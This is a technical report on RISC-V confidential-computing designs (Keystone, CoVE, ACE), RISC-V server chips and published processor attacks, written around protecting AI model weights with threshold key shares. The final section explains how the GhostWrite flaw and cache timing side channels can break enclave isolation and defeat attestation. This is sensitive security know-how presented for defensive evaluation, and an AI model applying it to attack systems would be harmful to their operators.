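Developers who wanted to use Keystone to hold a key share in late 2026 would therefore have to maintain the monitor themselves. The license permits this, and the machine-mode code is about 11,000 lines, which a small team could review. The developers would also need a chip with a real device key and a way to learn of new flaws.

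## Confidential virtual machines on RISC-V

Keystone can isolate a small program that releases a key share. The machine that requests the shares is harder to protect because it runs a large model, an operating system, an inference server and GPU drivers, and adapting all of them to an enclave would be a lot of work. Cloud customers already rent whole virtual machines, so it is easier to isolate the virtual machine from the hypervisor and leave the software inside it unchanged. AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA do this, and Rivos' *RISC-V Confidential Computing* (2025) presents CoVE, the Confidential VM Extension, as the RISC-V equivalent.

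A guest operating system contains far more code that must be trusted than Keystone's runtime does. But Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue in *ACE* that a virtual machine is a natural boundary for isolation because it exposes a smaller attack surface than an isolated process.

### The hypervisor and its two supervisors

CoVE needs a processor with RISC-V's hypervisor extension, which adds separate privilege levels for guest systems. Three programs then manage the confidential guests:

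- The host hypervisor, such as Linux's KVM, decides which guests run, when they run and which memory they get. The guests do not have to trust it.
- The TEE security manager (TSM) creates guests at the hypervisor's request. It keeps the page tables that translate each guest's addresses into physical memory. It does not schedule guests or handle interrupts.
- The root domain security manager (RDSM) runs in machine mode, like Keystone's monitor, and controls which part of memory the processor can use at any moment.

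The hypervisor and the TSM run in separate supervisor domains. A supervisor domain is an environment for an operating system or hypervisor, with its own region of physical memory. The hypervisor cannot jump into the TSM's domain, so every request passes through the RDSM:

1. The hypervisor makes a call, which stops it and starts the RDSM.
2. The RDSM changes the register that selects the memory permissions, then starts the TSM.
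3. The TSM checks the request, carries it out and calls the RDSM.
4. The RDSM restores the hypervisor's permissions and resumes it.

The hypervisor starts a guest through a series of these calls. It creates an empty guest, donates memory for the guest's page tables and reserves a range of guest addresses. It then adds the pages of the guest's image, which the TSM measures, and empty pages, which the TSM fills with zeros. The hypervisor must then create the virtual processors and finalize the guest before it can run the guest. Another call destroys the guest.

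The guest can also call the TSM, and would do so to request the attestation evidence it needs to get a key share. This evidence has three linked parts, covering the platform, the TSM and the guest. According to Rivos, the hardware root of trust checks and certifies each layer as it loads, as in DICE, and the certificate chain starts with the chip maker. A share holder therefore needs known good values for the firmware and the TSM as well as for the guest's image.

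### One page, from the host to a guest and back

Suppose a machine has 4,096 MiB of memory, and the hypervisor is about to give a guest the 4 KiB page that starts at 3,000 MiB.

1. **Convert.** The hypervisor offers the page. The RDSM removes the hypervisor's permission to use it, has the processor cores discard any cached copies of the old permission, and gives the page to the confidential domain.
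2. **Fill and measure.** The hypervisor points to a page of the guest's image in its own memory. The TSM copies the contents into the converted page, adds them to the guest's measurement and enters the page in the guest's page table.
3. **Use.** The guest reads and writes the page. If the hypervisor tries to read it, the processor blocks the access and reports a fault to the RDSM.
4. **Reclaim.** The hypervisor destroys the guest and asks for the page back. The trusted software clears the page before the RDSM restores the hypervisor's permission.

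Clearing the page in step 4 matters most for a key share. Without it, the hypervisor could destroy a guest just after the guest received a share and then read the share from the returned page.

The guest and the hypervisor exchange network and disk data through shared pages, which work like Keystone's shared buffer. The guest has to encrypt whatever it puts there.

### A permission for every page

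Keystone has too few PMP entries for a server that moves individual pages among many guests. The memory protection table (named the memory tracking table in earlier drafts) removes this limit because it is stored in main memory instead of processor registers.

Each supervisor domain has its own table of memory permissions. As Rivos described it in 2025, every page has one of four settings: no access, read and execute, read and write, or all three. The example machine has 1,048,576 pages of 4 KiB, so at two bits per page the permissions for one domain would take 256 KiB. A single setting can also cover a larger block of 2 MiB or 1 GiB.

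*Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) explains how the protection table works with the existing checks. The processor first uses the page tables to translate a program's address into a physical one. It then looks up the physical address in the current domain's protection table, and any PMP rules still apply. The protection table does not translate addresses, so an error in a page table cannot give access to memory that the protection table blocks.

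The protection table separates the hypervisor from the confidential domain, but not the guests in that domain from one another. The TSM separates the guests with its page tables, so an attacker who rents a confidential guest and finds a flaw in the TSM might reach a key share in another customer's guest on the same machine.

### The same check for devices

A network card or GPU can read and write memory without involving the processor, so a check inside the processor does not stop it. Devices also keep working while their domain is paused. The draft specification therefore adds a checker between the devices and memory. The checker identifies which device sent each request, finds the protection table of the domain that owns the device, and blocks the request if the table forbids it.

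This keeps the hypervisor's devices out of the guests' memory. However, a guest that runs a large model needs its GPU to access confidential pages directly. Otherwise the guest must copy all data through shared pages, which Rivos says causes high latency and poor throughput. CoVE-IO, a companion specification, lets the guest accept a device using TDISP, a protocol that Microsoft's HSM also supports. The TSM opens an encrypted channel to the device and generates the keys that encrypt the PCIe link between the device and the processor. The device cannot read or write confidential memory until the guest accepts it.

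A share holder could do without CoVE-IO, since it exchanges only a few kilobytes per release.

### Why CoVE does not guarantee encrypted memory

CoVE encrypts the link to a GPU, but a processor can comply with CoVE and still store the guests' data unencrypted on its memory chips. CoVE's permissions, like Keystone's PMP rules, do not stop an operator who taps the wires to those chips.

Sahita and colleagues call memory encryption "platform-specific" and put it outside the RISC-V instruction set. A chip maker can use a different key for each supervisor domain or leave encryption out. The RISC-V Security Model, a separate document, covers the requirements.

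Encrypting memory without protecting it against changes would not be enough either. The protection table is in main memory, so an operator who could alter it there might open a guest's pages to the hypervisor. A developer considering a CoVE machine as a share holder should ask its maker whether it encrypts memory, detects changes to it and rejects old data written back to it.

### Deployment models and their hardware

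According to Matsushita and Kourai's *Software-defined SEV for Confidential VMs Based on the Delegation Architecture in RISC-V*, CoVE defines three deployment models. Public projects have used at least two of them. In Model 1, the TSM runs in memory that the hardware has set aside, as in the design above. Model 3, for embedded systems, runs the TSM in machine mode with the firmware.

| | Model 1 | Model 3, as in ACE |
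|---|---|---|
| Where the TSM runs | In its own supervisor domain | In machine mode |
| Division of memory | Protection table, PMP or both | Two fixed regions, set with PMP at startup |
| Creation of a guest | A series of calls | One call |
| Protection from devices | IOMMU and the table checker | IOPMP |
| Interrupt controller | Advanced Interrupt Architecture | A basic controller is enough |

An IOMMU translates and restricts the addresses that devices use, and IOPMP applies PMP-like rules to devices. Both models need a hardware root of trust for a remote party to trust their attestation.

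Model 1 does not strictly need the protection table, because the RDSM can use PMP to give the confidential domain a few large ranges of memory. Moving a single page back to the hypervisor would split a range and use up more PMP entries, so the division has to stay mostly fixed. This is inconvenient for a cloud company but would hardly affect a machine with one guest that holds a key share.

### ACE

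ACE, from IBM Research and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, is the open TSM for Model 3. It targets mid-range and high-end embedded processors that run a known set of programs for a long time. A machine that holds a key share fits that description better than a general cloud server.

The fixed division of memory lets ACE leave out most of CoVE's interface. The hypervisor starts an ordinary virtual machine, which then requests promotion. ACE copies the machine into confidential memory, measures it and checks the measurement in one uninterrupted step. Three calls (promote, run and destroy) replace CoVE's longer series. Ozga and colleagues count 18 further calls in full CoVE, including 16 complex ones for managing page tables.

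Promotion is still the riskiest call, because the hypervisor supplies the page tables that ACE reads. A malicious hypervisor could insert a pointer to another guest's page. A TSM that did not check the pointer would then copy that page, perhaps with a key share in it, into the attacker's guest. ACE uses different Rust types for addresses inside and outside confidential memory, and it validates every address the hypervisor supplies. It also represents each confidential page as an object that can have only one owner, so the compiler rejects code that would give the same page to two guests.

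These rules hold only if the code that bypasses Rust's checks, about 240 of ACE's 8,000 lines, is correct. The team uses RefinedRust to specify what this code must do and proves that it does so in the Rocq proof assistant, which checks every step. By 2025, the team had proved memory safety for a core part of ACE, but it had not finished the rest of the code or proved that one guest's secrets cannot reach another. The proofs also assume correct hardware and exclude physical attacks, so calling the whole system "formally verified" would be an overstatement.

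In ACE, the guest's owner encrypts a file containing the guest's secrets and expected measurements, and only the TSM on the chosen machine can decrypt it. A dealer could put a 32-byte key share in this file, and ACE would pass the share only to a guest whose measurements match. The file format also supports post-quantum encryption with ML-KEM. However, Ozga and colleagues do not describe a version counter, so the host might roll the guest back to a version with a known flaw.

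Ozga and colleagues measured ACE on a SiFive P550 board, which has four 1.4 GHz cores and 16 GB of memory. They call the board the first RISC-V hardware on the market to support virtualization. ACE reserved the upper half of the memory for confidential guests.

| Test | Confidential guest compared with an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Processor benchmark with 4, 8 and 16 parallel copies | 3.3%, 2.3% and 0.7% slower |
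| Memory mapping and page faults | 5% to 16% faster |
| Web server throughput | About half |
| Startup time | Up to 30 seconds, instead of about 10 |

The web server is slower because all its data passes through shared pages and because ACE clears the processor's caches at every switch to the hypervisor. Throughput fell by up to a factor of eight when the guest had more virtual processors than the board had cores. These slowdowns would not matter for a share holder that answers a few requests an hour.

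The board's security gaps matter more than its speed. It has no IOPMP, and PMP checks only the processor's own requests, so it alone cannot stop a device under the hypervisor's control from reading a guest's memory. The board also has no root of trust for attestation, so the team built a fixed key into the software. Anyone with that key could decrypt a file encrypted for the board and read the key share in it.

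### What is ratified and what is still a draft

RISC-V specifications can still change during development and stabilization. Once RISC-V International freezes a specification, only critical problems justify a change, according to the organization's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*. The specification then goes through a 30-day public review and votes by the steering committee and the board, and becomes version 1.0 when ratified.

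The extensions CoVE builds on have completed this process, but CoVE and the supervisor domains have not. The table combines the organization's lists and votes with the latest public version numbers.

| Piece | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor extension | Ratified | November 2021 |
| Advanced Interrupt Architecture | Ratified | June 2023 |
| IOMMU | Ratified | Latest version February 2026 |
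| Supervisor domains and memory protection table | Draft | Version 0.49 in July 2026 |
| CoVE | Draft | Version 0.7, in stabilization in August 2025 |
| CoVE-IO | Draft | Version 0.2 in August 2025 |
| IOPMP | Draft | In progress in March 2026 |

In August 2026, RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* did not contain CoVE, CoVE-IO or the supervisor domains. The organization's *RISC-V Vote Status* lists no vote that year to freeze or ratify any of the three. In votes that closed on July 1, the steering committee gave the groups writing them another year.

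The schedule has slipped repeatedly. In *Updates on RISC-V Confidential VM Extension (CoVE) and CoVE-IO* (September 2024), Sahita and Patra expected CoVE to enter public review almost immediately. In August 2025, Sahita and colleagues aimed for ratification by the end of September. A chip maker that builds the protection table into silicon in late 2026 would therefore risk having to support a version that differs from the final standard.

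The supporting software is at an early stage too. On July 21, 2026, *Add Smsdid and Smmpt supervisor domain protection* (Pathak, 2026) proposed support for the table in OpenSBI, the open firmware that many RISC-V machines run in machine mode. Linux started in an emulator with the table active, and a test confirmed that the kernel could not read the firmware's memory. Pathak had not yet tested more than one supervisor domain, but isolating a confidential guest requires at least two.

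Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Computing MC* (2026) lists AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX among recently merged Linux features, but nothing for RISC-V. ACE relies on kernel patches that Linux maintainers had not accepted when Ozga and colleagues wrote their paper.

### The October 2026 demonstration

*CoVE in Action* (Cui and He, 2026) announced the most practical use of CoVE so far, a planned demonstration of Model 1 running "end-to-end on real RISC-V hardware" at the Linux Plumbers Conference in Prague. Xiaoxia Cui works at DAMO, Alibaba's research institute, and Ruoqing He at LingCage. Their system builds on OpenSBI and on Kata Containers, which runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine, so cloud operators could start a confidential guest with tools they already use.

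The conference scheduled the talk for 16:00 on October 7, 2026. As of that date, no public source had confirmed that the demonstration took place. Cui and He's announcement does not name the processor. The conference's *RISC-V MC* (2026) mentions the SpacemiT K3 as new silicon that meets RVA23, the current RISC-V profile for application processors. In 2025, He was still simulating hardware while waiting for such chips (*From Rust-VMM to KataContainers*). The K3 is thus a plausible candidate, but DAMO also designs its own RISC-V processor cores, and no public source connects the K3 or DAMO's cores to the demonstration.

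Cui and He emphasize that the system needs "no special hardware", only standard RISC-V silicon. This makes CoVE easier to try, but it probably leaves several gaps for a share holder:

- The protection table is not part of any ratified standard, so the RDSM presumably divides memory with PMP, in a few large ranges.
- The matching checker for devices would be missing as well. Unless the chip has an IOMMU or IOPMP that the RDSM controls, a device could read the guests' memory.
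- Standard RISC-V does not include memory encryption, so an operator could read a share from the wires between the processor and its memory.
- The announcement mentions remote attestation but not where the signing key is stored. If the key is in ordinary firmware, whoever can read that firmware can forge a report.

Before sending a real share to such a machine, a dealer would need the chip maker to confirm that a root of trust holds the signing key and that the operator cannot extract it.

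## RISC-V server processors and their readiness for AI workloads

A model developer who wants to run Keystone or CoVE in a data center needs a RISC-V server. The first servers that meet the RVA23 profile arrived in 2026, and very few exist.

### What a developer can buy or rent

On August 24, 2026, SiFive (2026) introduced BigSky, a server for standard racks. It has 32 of the company's P870-D cores, 256 GB of memory and 64 lanes of PCIe Gen 5, the connection that GPUs use. SiFive makes it in limited quantities and says that demand exceeds supply, so a developer might get one or two but not enough to fill a data center. *SiFive BigSky Ships the First RISC-V Server* (Burke, 2026) describes it mainly as a machine on which cloud companies can adapt their software while they design their own chips.

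The Chinese company SpacemiT unveiled its V100 server processor in October 2026. *Server-class 46-core RISC-V CPU runs mainstream Linux* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the chip has 46 cores and supports up to 2 TB of memory, but that SpacemiT has not disclosed a price or a delivery date. Phoronix rates the V100 as less advanced than current Intel, AMD and Arm server chips, but had not yet been able to test one (*SpacemiT Announces The V100 Server-Class RISC-V Processor*). SpacemiT's eight-core K3 is for embedded and edge computers.

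Alibaba licenses its XuanTie cores to other chip makers, including Sophgo, another Chinese company, whose SG2042 and SG2044 processors have 64 XuanTie cores each. It is unclear whether Sophgo could still supply these processors in quantity in late 2026. Renting a RISC-V machine is easier, at least for small tests. In 2024, the French cloud company Scaleway offered one with a Chinese processor for cents an hour, according to TechRadar. The machine stores its data on eMMC, the slow flash memory used in cheap phones.

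Tenstorrent sells a RISC-V product for AI, but it is an accelerator, not a server processor. Its Blackhole chip has 768 RISC-V cores and became generally available in April 2026, according to AI Central's *Full Stack or Bust* (2026). In June, *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) described a possible purchase of the company by Qualcomm for $8 billion to $10 billion. As of October, there was no clear public confirmation of a deal.

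Qualcomm bought Ventana, which had announced its Veyron server processors in 2022 and 2023. The Chip Letter's *Qualcomm's Ventana RISC-V Acquisition* dates the acquisition's announcement to December 10, 2025, and suggests that Qualcomm wanted Ventana's engineers and designs more than its products. The engineers now contribute to Qualcomm's Oryon cores, which use Arm's instruction set. Qualcomm has also announced a 250-core server processor, the Dragonfly C1000, which Meta plans to deploy from 2028. The Decoder's *Qualcomm enters the data center market with its own processor* does not specify the chip's instruction set, so it is too early to call the C1000 a successor to Ventana's processors.

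According to news reports in the autumn of 2025, Meta was buying Rivos. At about the same time, Rivos announced that it had provisioned a root of trust in its own processor. A year later, there was still no clear public confirmation that outside customers could buy the processor. If Meta keeps it for its own data centers, other developers will not be able to use it.

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that no public statement by the maker clearly settles the point.

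| Processor | Designer, country | Foundry | Status, October 2026 | Virtualization | Confidential-computing hardware | Memory encryption | Endorsement key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P870-D in BigSky | SiFive, US | Unconfirmed | On sale in limited quantities | Yes | WorldGuard isolation | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| V100 | SpacemiT, China | Unconfirmed | Announced | Yes | PMP; IOPMP announced in 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
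| K3 | SpacemiT, China | Unconfirmed | Offered for embedded and edge use | Yes | PMP | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| XuanTie cores | Alibaba, China | Each chip maker's choice | Licensed to chip makers | Varies by core | Varies by chip | Varies by chip | Normally the chip maker |
| SG2042, SG2044 | Sophgo, China | Unconfirmed | Supply unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
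| Blackhole | Tenstorrent, US and Canada | TSMC | On sale as an accelerator | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Veyron V2 | Ventana (now Qualcomm), US | Unconfirmed | No server confirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Rivos processor | Rivos, US | Unconfirmed | Sale to outsiders unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Darjeeling root of trust | Unconfirmed | Probably Rivos |
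| Arbel | NextSilicon, Israel | Unconfirmed | Announced for early 2028 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Unless the maker says who holds the endorsement key, a dealer cannot tell who could certify a fake machine. A developer should ask about this first, because the other columns do not matter to a remote party without a trustworthy endorsement.

### An open instruction set with closed cores

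RISC-V is a public description of what each instruction does. A company that follows it still has to design its own circuit, and can keep the RTL (the code that describes that circuit) secret, as SiFive does with the P870-D. In a talk at the Hot Chips conference, SiFive listed "RISC-V is an open-source processor" among the myths about the standard, according to ServeTheHome's *Update on RISC-V Standards and Adoption at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

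Some cores have public RTL, including Rocket Chip, Alibaba's XuanTie C910 (published as OpenC910), and XiangShan, an open Chinese design. But public RTL can reveal little about a product that uses such designs, as the V100 shows. Six of its 46 cores are XiangShan. The other 40 are X100 cores, which SpacemiT developed from OpenC910, according to heise online's *RISC-V CPU for servers with 12-nanometer technology from China*.

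Alibaba published OpenC910 in 2021, shortly before RISC-V International ratified the hypervisor extension. The logic that separates virtual machines on SpacemiT's X100 core is therefore presumably the company's own addition, and there is no clear sign that it has published this logic. A reviewer could read the older part of the core but not the part that protects a virtual machine. The root of trust, memory controllers and fuses are outside the cores.

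### What the Server Platform specification requires

One version of Linux can run on servers from different makers only if the servers share certain features. RISC-V International's *The RISC-V Server Platform*, ratified on May 6, 2026, specifies the features that operating systems and hypervisors can rely on. SpacemiT claims its V100 is the first chip to comply fully.

The requirements in RISC-V International's *Server Platform Hardware Rules* include several things that a share holder could use:

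- RVA23 cores, which support virtual machines.
- A source of random bits.
- A battery-backed clock, which Earl Grey lacks, for checking whether certificates have expired.
- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component that can record and sign boot measurements.
- A hardware root of trust, isolated from the main processor. OpenTitan and Caliptra appear as open examples.

The root of trust must also manage the machine's life cycle. In the "recoverable debug" state, for example, engineers can inspect part of the system while the root of trust keeps its secrets protected. Decommissioning the machine must make those secrets permanently inaccessible and revoke the attestation keys derived from them.

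But the specification only recommends that the root of trust have a secure identity and support attestation, so a server can comply even if it can't give a dealer a report signed by its root of trust. The TPM's reports are a weaker substitute, because the TPM signs the measurements that the boot firmware sends it.

The rules on Secure Boot, which checks signatures on startup software, also favor whoever has the machine. Unless someone has locked the server down, a physically present user must be able to turn off Secure Boot or replace all its keys. This is sensible when the user owns the server, but the operator of a rented server is physically present too. A dealer therefore needs evidence of the server's current settings as well as the model of server.

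The platform rules do not require CoVE, supervisor domains or memory encryption, and they set no requirements for a protected link between a confidential guest and a GPU. Requiring CoVE would have been difficult while it was still a draft. RISC-V International never revises a ratified specification, so adding these requirements would take a new one. Memory encryption is further behind. SiFive's Hot Chips talk listed "memory encryption contexts" among the security features still in progress.

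### A terabyte against 32 bytes

A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up about 1 TB. A 32-byte key share is about 31 billion times smaller.

BigSky's 256 GB of memory could hold about a quarter of this model, and its 3.84 TB drive could store three copies of the encrypted file. Downloading the file would take at least 320 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the top speed of its network card, while a key share would take a tiny fraction of a second.

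The V100 could hold the whole model in memory. It can read 307 GB per second, so reading every weight once takes about 3.3 seconds. A dense model uses all its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), so a single user would wait at least 3.3 seconds per token. A model that used only 5% of its weights for each token would read 50 GB in 0.16 seconds, which limits it to about six tokens per second before counting calculation time. A service with many users would need accelerators. If each had 192 GB of memory, the weights alone would fill more than five of them.

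### Holding a share

A RISC-V server is far larger than a key-share holder needs to be, but it could still serve as one if it isolated the small program that releases the share from everything else.

BigSky's processor includes an isolation system called WorldGuard, according to ServerNews' *SiFive представила первый RISC-V-сервер BigSky SF-2U870* (2026). Such systems label each memory request with the number of a "world", and the memory or device refuses requests from worlds without permission. A developer could put the release program in one world and Linux in another. Sahita and colleagues describe a version proposed for the RISC-V standard in which the assignments stay fixed until the machine restarts. This would be inconvenient for a cloud company that creates virtual machines all day, but it suits a release program that runs for months.

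SpacemiT's *RISC-V Breakthrough*, from January 2025, describes V100 firmware that supports OP-TEE, an open operating system for small protected programs, which could include one that releases key shares. At the time, SpacemiT was demonstrating the system on a programmable chip, so a buyer would have to ask whether the finished V100 supports OP-TEE in the same way.

Neither feature encrypts memory or provides an endorsement. Until the makers explain who certifies these machines and how, a dealer has no good reason to choose one over an Earl Grey chip, which is smaller, has a documented identity and has been evaluated by a laboratory.

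### Running the key-release service

When several devices hold shares, the key-release service can be an ordinary network program. It receives requests, collects certificates and revocation lists, forwards them to the share holders and keeps a log. The holders check the evidence themselves, so the service never handles a readable share.

BigSky could run this service now. It supports Ubuntu 26.04 LTS and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, and a developer could run the usual databases and web servers on either. Choosing RISC-V would add little secrecy, because an attacker who took over the service could only block or delay releases. If the service made the decisions for the holders, an attacker could do more, and BigSky has no confirmed way to isolate the service from the machine's operator.

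### Hosting confidential inference with a GPU

The machine that runs the model has the most demanding role, because it combines the key shares, decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerators. This table lists its requirements and what is available on RISC-V.

| Requirement | Purpose | State on RISC-V, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | Keeps the hypervisor from reading the weights | CoVE is a draft; research software exists |
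| Processor attestation | Lets share holders check the requester | Optional in the server specification; no production service confirmed |
| GPU attestation | Lets the guest check the GPU | NVIDIA GPUs provide it; use from a RISC-V guest unconfirmed |
| Protected PCIe traffic | Keeps the weights secret on the way to the GPU | CoVE-IO is a draft; no server confirmed |
| Driver support | Lets the guest run the model on the GPU | CUDA runs on BigSky; confidential mode unconfirmed |
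| Memory encryption | Stops an operator from tapping the memory wires | Left to chip makers; no server confirmed |

Driver support has advanced the most. SiFive reports that CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, runs on BigSky, which can serve as the head node, preparing data and directing the GPUs. The chassis has room for double-width cards (Lilly, 2026, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*). SiFive also plans to add NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's fast connection for other companies' processors, to future platforms.

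With these pieces, a developer could run a model on NVIDIA GPUs from a RISC-V server in its own building. If another company operated the server, the same pieces would not stop that company from reading the weights. An ordinary CUDA program holds the weights in memory that the operating system can read, then sends them across PCIe to the GPU. All the weights must cross PCIe at least once, so an operator who recorded the traffic on an unprotected link would have a copy of the model.

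SpacemiT offers a V100 server with space for eight accelerators and lists the Kunlunxin M100, a Chinese AI chip, as compatible. In its announcement, SpacemiT does not state whether a guest can attest the M100 or encrypt its traffic. Another Chinese company, Lanxin, has announced the LX500, which combines 48 RISC-V cores with AI engines in one processor, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers roll out new RISC-V server CPUs for AI demand* (2026). That design could avoid sending weights over PCIe to a separate accelerator, although the weights would still need protection in memory.

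NextSilicon's Arbel is further off, with 64-core and 128-core versions due in early 2028 according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *NextSilicon Expands RISC-V Strategy with Enterprise AI and HPC Processor Roadmap* (2026). XPU.pub's *NextSilicon Arbel chip with exposed die* (2026) lists PCIe Gen 6, but link encryption is an optional part of PCIe, so a buyer would have to ask for it. Because CoVE is unratified and new server chips take years to design, a RISC-V host for confidential inference is unlikely to be on general sale before 2028. Until then, the model has to run on an AMD, Intel or Arm host.

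### Sanctions and jurisdiction

Sophgo shows how quickly a chip supplier can become unreliable. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, reportedly stopped supplying the company in 2024 after investigators linked one of Sophgo's chips to a Huawei processor. In January 2025, the US government put Sophgo on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send it goods or technology covered by US export controls. The listing alone does not bar anyone from buying from Sophgo, but a designer that loses its foundry may have no replacement chips to sell, and its customers may also worry about firmware updates.

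A threshold scheme can survive such a loss if the developer acts in time. If a V100 holds one share in a 2-of-3 scheme and new sanctions cut off its updates, the dealer can issue new shares that leave out the V100. If the developer waits and a second holder fails, the key is lost unless the V100 still works.

The same political divisions can make a foreign share holder useful. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so one government could try to compel any two of them to sign firmware that releases shares. SiFive is American too, so using BigSky would not remove this risk. A share on a SpacemiT machine would be harder for the US government to reach, though easier for the Chinese government. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, two American holders could still recover the key, so the developer would have to put each share under a different government.

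This advantage comes from the maker's country and has little to do with RISC-V, since Hygon's x86 processors already offer a Chinese TEE. Using chips from different countries can also require extra work on the other share holders. The V100 supports Chinese cryptographic standards, including the SM2 signature scheme, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026). If its attestation reports used SM2, an Earl Grey chip would need new firmware to check them.

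## Published attacks on RISC-V enclaves and open processor cores

Keystone and CoVE depend on the processor to enforce the limits set by their trusted software. Researchers have found commercial RISC-V chips that fail to enforce such limits, and many less serious bugs in open cores. The consequences for a key share depend on which layer failed, because a company can fix the trusted software with an update, but a flaw in silicon remains for the life of the chip.

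### GhostWrite and other flaws in silicon

The most serious published flaw, GhostWrite, affects the C910 and C920, two cores from Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lets a program with no special privileges write to any address in physical memory.

Programs normally use virtual addresses. The processor translates each one into a physical address and checks that the program has permission to use it. GhostWrite comes from a few faulty instructions in the vector extension, which processes many numbers at once. These instructions treat the address a program supplies as a physical address and write a byte there, bypassing both translation and the caches.

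Thomas and colleagues overwrote part of the Linux kernel in under a second, giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. They also overwrote OpenSBI, the machine-mode firmware. They could also read any part of memory by altering page tables. This took 32 to 94 seconds and worked in all 20 attempts, on three C910 boards. The attack also worked from inside a Docker container, which normally confines a program, and on C910 servers that Scaleway rents out.

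The team did this without a bug in OpenSBI, and an attacker would not need one in a security monitor either. Keystone's monitor also runs in machine mode, so an attacker on a C910 could replace its code after it had started. The attestation report would still contain the approved hash, because the root of trust computes that hash at startup. A dealer would accept the report and send the key share to a machine the attacker controls.

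PMP would probably not stop GhostWrite. Cheang and colleagues note that OpenSBI uses PMP to protect its own memory. Thomas and colleagues could overwrite that memory, which suggests that GhostWrite bypasses PMP too. In any case, an attacker who runs code in machine mode can usually rewrite the PMP entries.

T-Head cannot repair the circuit in chips it has already sold. Intel and AMD have corrected some processor flaws with microcode updates, but these RISC-V chips cannot be updated this way. The remaining option is to turn off the vector extension, which Linux has done since version 6.14. On a C910 board, turning it off made copying memory up to 33% slower and filling it up to 8% slower. The slowdown for a whole system is unknown, because no Linux distribution used vector instructions in its kernel and standard libraries when the team ran its tests.

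This fix protects Linux from its users, but an enclave must be protected from Linux itself. An operator who controls the machine could boot an older kernel that leaves the vector extension on. The monitor would have to keep the extension off, and a dealer would need evidence that it can do so on that chip.

The researchers told T-Head about the flaws in February 2024 and Scaleway in April, according to Michely's *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (2024). There was still no update that August. *CVE-2024-44067* (2024), the vulnerability record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists T-Head's TH1520 and Sophgo's SG2042 as the affected products.

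Thomas and colleagues found GhostWrite by fuzzing, which means feeding a processor random instructions and looking for wrong behavior. Their tool, RISCover, needs no source code. It runs the same short instruction sequence on chips from different makers and flags any chip whose result differs from the majority. The team tested all the 64-bit RISC-V processors for Linux that consumers could buy, which were eight models from T-Head, SiFive and SpacemiT. Five of the eight had one of the flaws in this table, all of which an ordinary program can trigger.

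| Flaw | Tested on | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostWrite (C910, C920) | Development boards, a workstation and cloud servers | Full control of memory, with 100% success on three boards | Vector extension off, copying up to 33% slower |
| C906 halt | Development boards | Processor stops at once | None |
| C908 halt | Development board | Processor stops at once | Vector extension off, copying up to 77% slower |
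| SpacemiT X60 halt | Laptop | Processor stops at once | Vector extension off, copying up to 65% slower |

The halting flaws could delay the release of a share but would not reveal it. None of the four flaws affects the three SiFive models, but SiFive's P550 accepted about 42 million undocumented instruction encodings. Thomas and colleagues suspect errors in the instruction decoder, because these encodings duplicate ordinary ones. They consider the effect on security unclear.

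It is unclear what these results mean for SpacemiT's V100 server processor. SpacemiT developed 40 of its 46 cores from OpenC910, the published version of the C910. That version omits the vector extension, so the V100 cannot have inherited GhostWrite from it. But SpacemiT's vector circuits must have come from another source, and the halting instructions on its older X60 core closely resemble vector instructions. RISCover is public, so a buyer could run it on a V100 before trusting the machine with a key share.

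### Side channels and speculative execution

A processor can enforce its memory access rules correctly and still leak secrets through timing. Gerlach, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *A Security RISC*, tested this on development boards with T-Head's C906 and SiFive's U74. The attacker was again an ordinary program, running on standard Linux. The team recovered keys from old, vulnerable versions of AES and RSA code with nearly 100% accuracy by observing the caches. It also found the Linux kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomizes to make other attacks harder, in less than 800 milliseconds with a 100% success rate.

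The attacks were more reliable than similar ones on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The team found no hardware defenses on either chip, and some features made attacks easier. The RISC-V manual required processors to provide a cycle counter, and any program on both boards could read it, which gave the attacker a very precise clock. T-Head had also added a non-standard instruction that removes chosen data from the cache.

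Gerlach and colleagues attacked ordinary Linux programs, not Keystone enclaves. An attacker who controls an enclave's host would have more power, because the operating system decides when the enclave runs and what shares the cache with it. Developers can protect a release program with cryptographic code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the key. This is practical for a program that only decrypts and re-encrypts a 32-byte share, but it would be much harder for a virtual machine with a whole operating system and a model.

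The monitor can also leak information. The code that Gerlach, Weber and colleagues published with their paper *Security RISC* includes a test in which a program uses the processor's instruction counter to see how many instructions ran in machine mode. If the monitor's signing code ran a different number of instructions for different keys, this count could reveal something about the attestation key. The monitor could prevent this, because machine-mode code can block access to the counter.

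Clearing the caches between programs helps prevent timing leaks, but software may not be able to clear everything. *Microarchitectural Timing Channels and their Prevention on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* examines five timing channels on Ariane, an open core now called CVA6. Resetting the processor's hidden state from software was slow and did not close the channels. Adding a single flush instruction closed all five with negligible extra hardware. The researchers could test this fix because the core is open. Only the manufacturer could add such an instruction to a closed chip.

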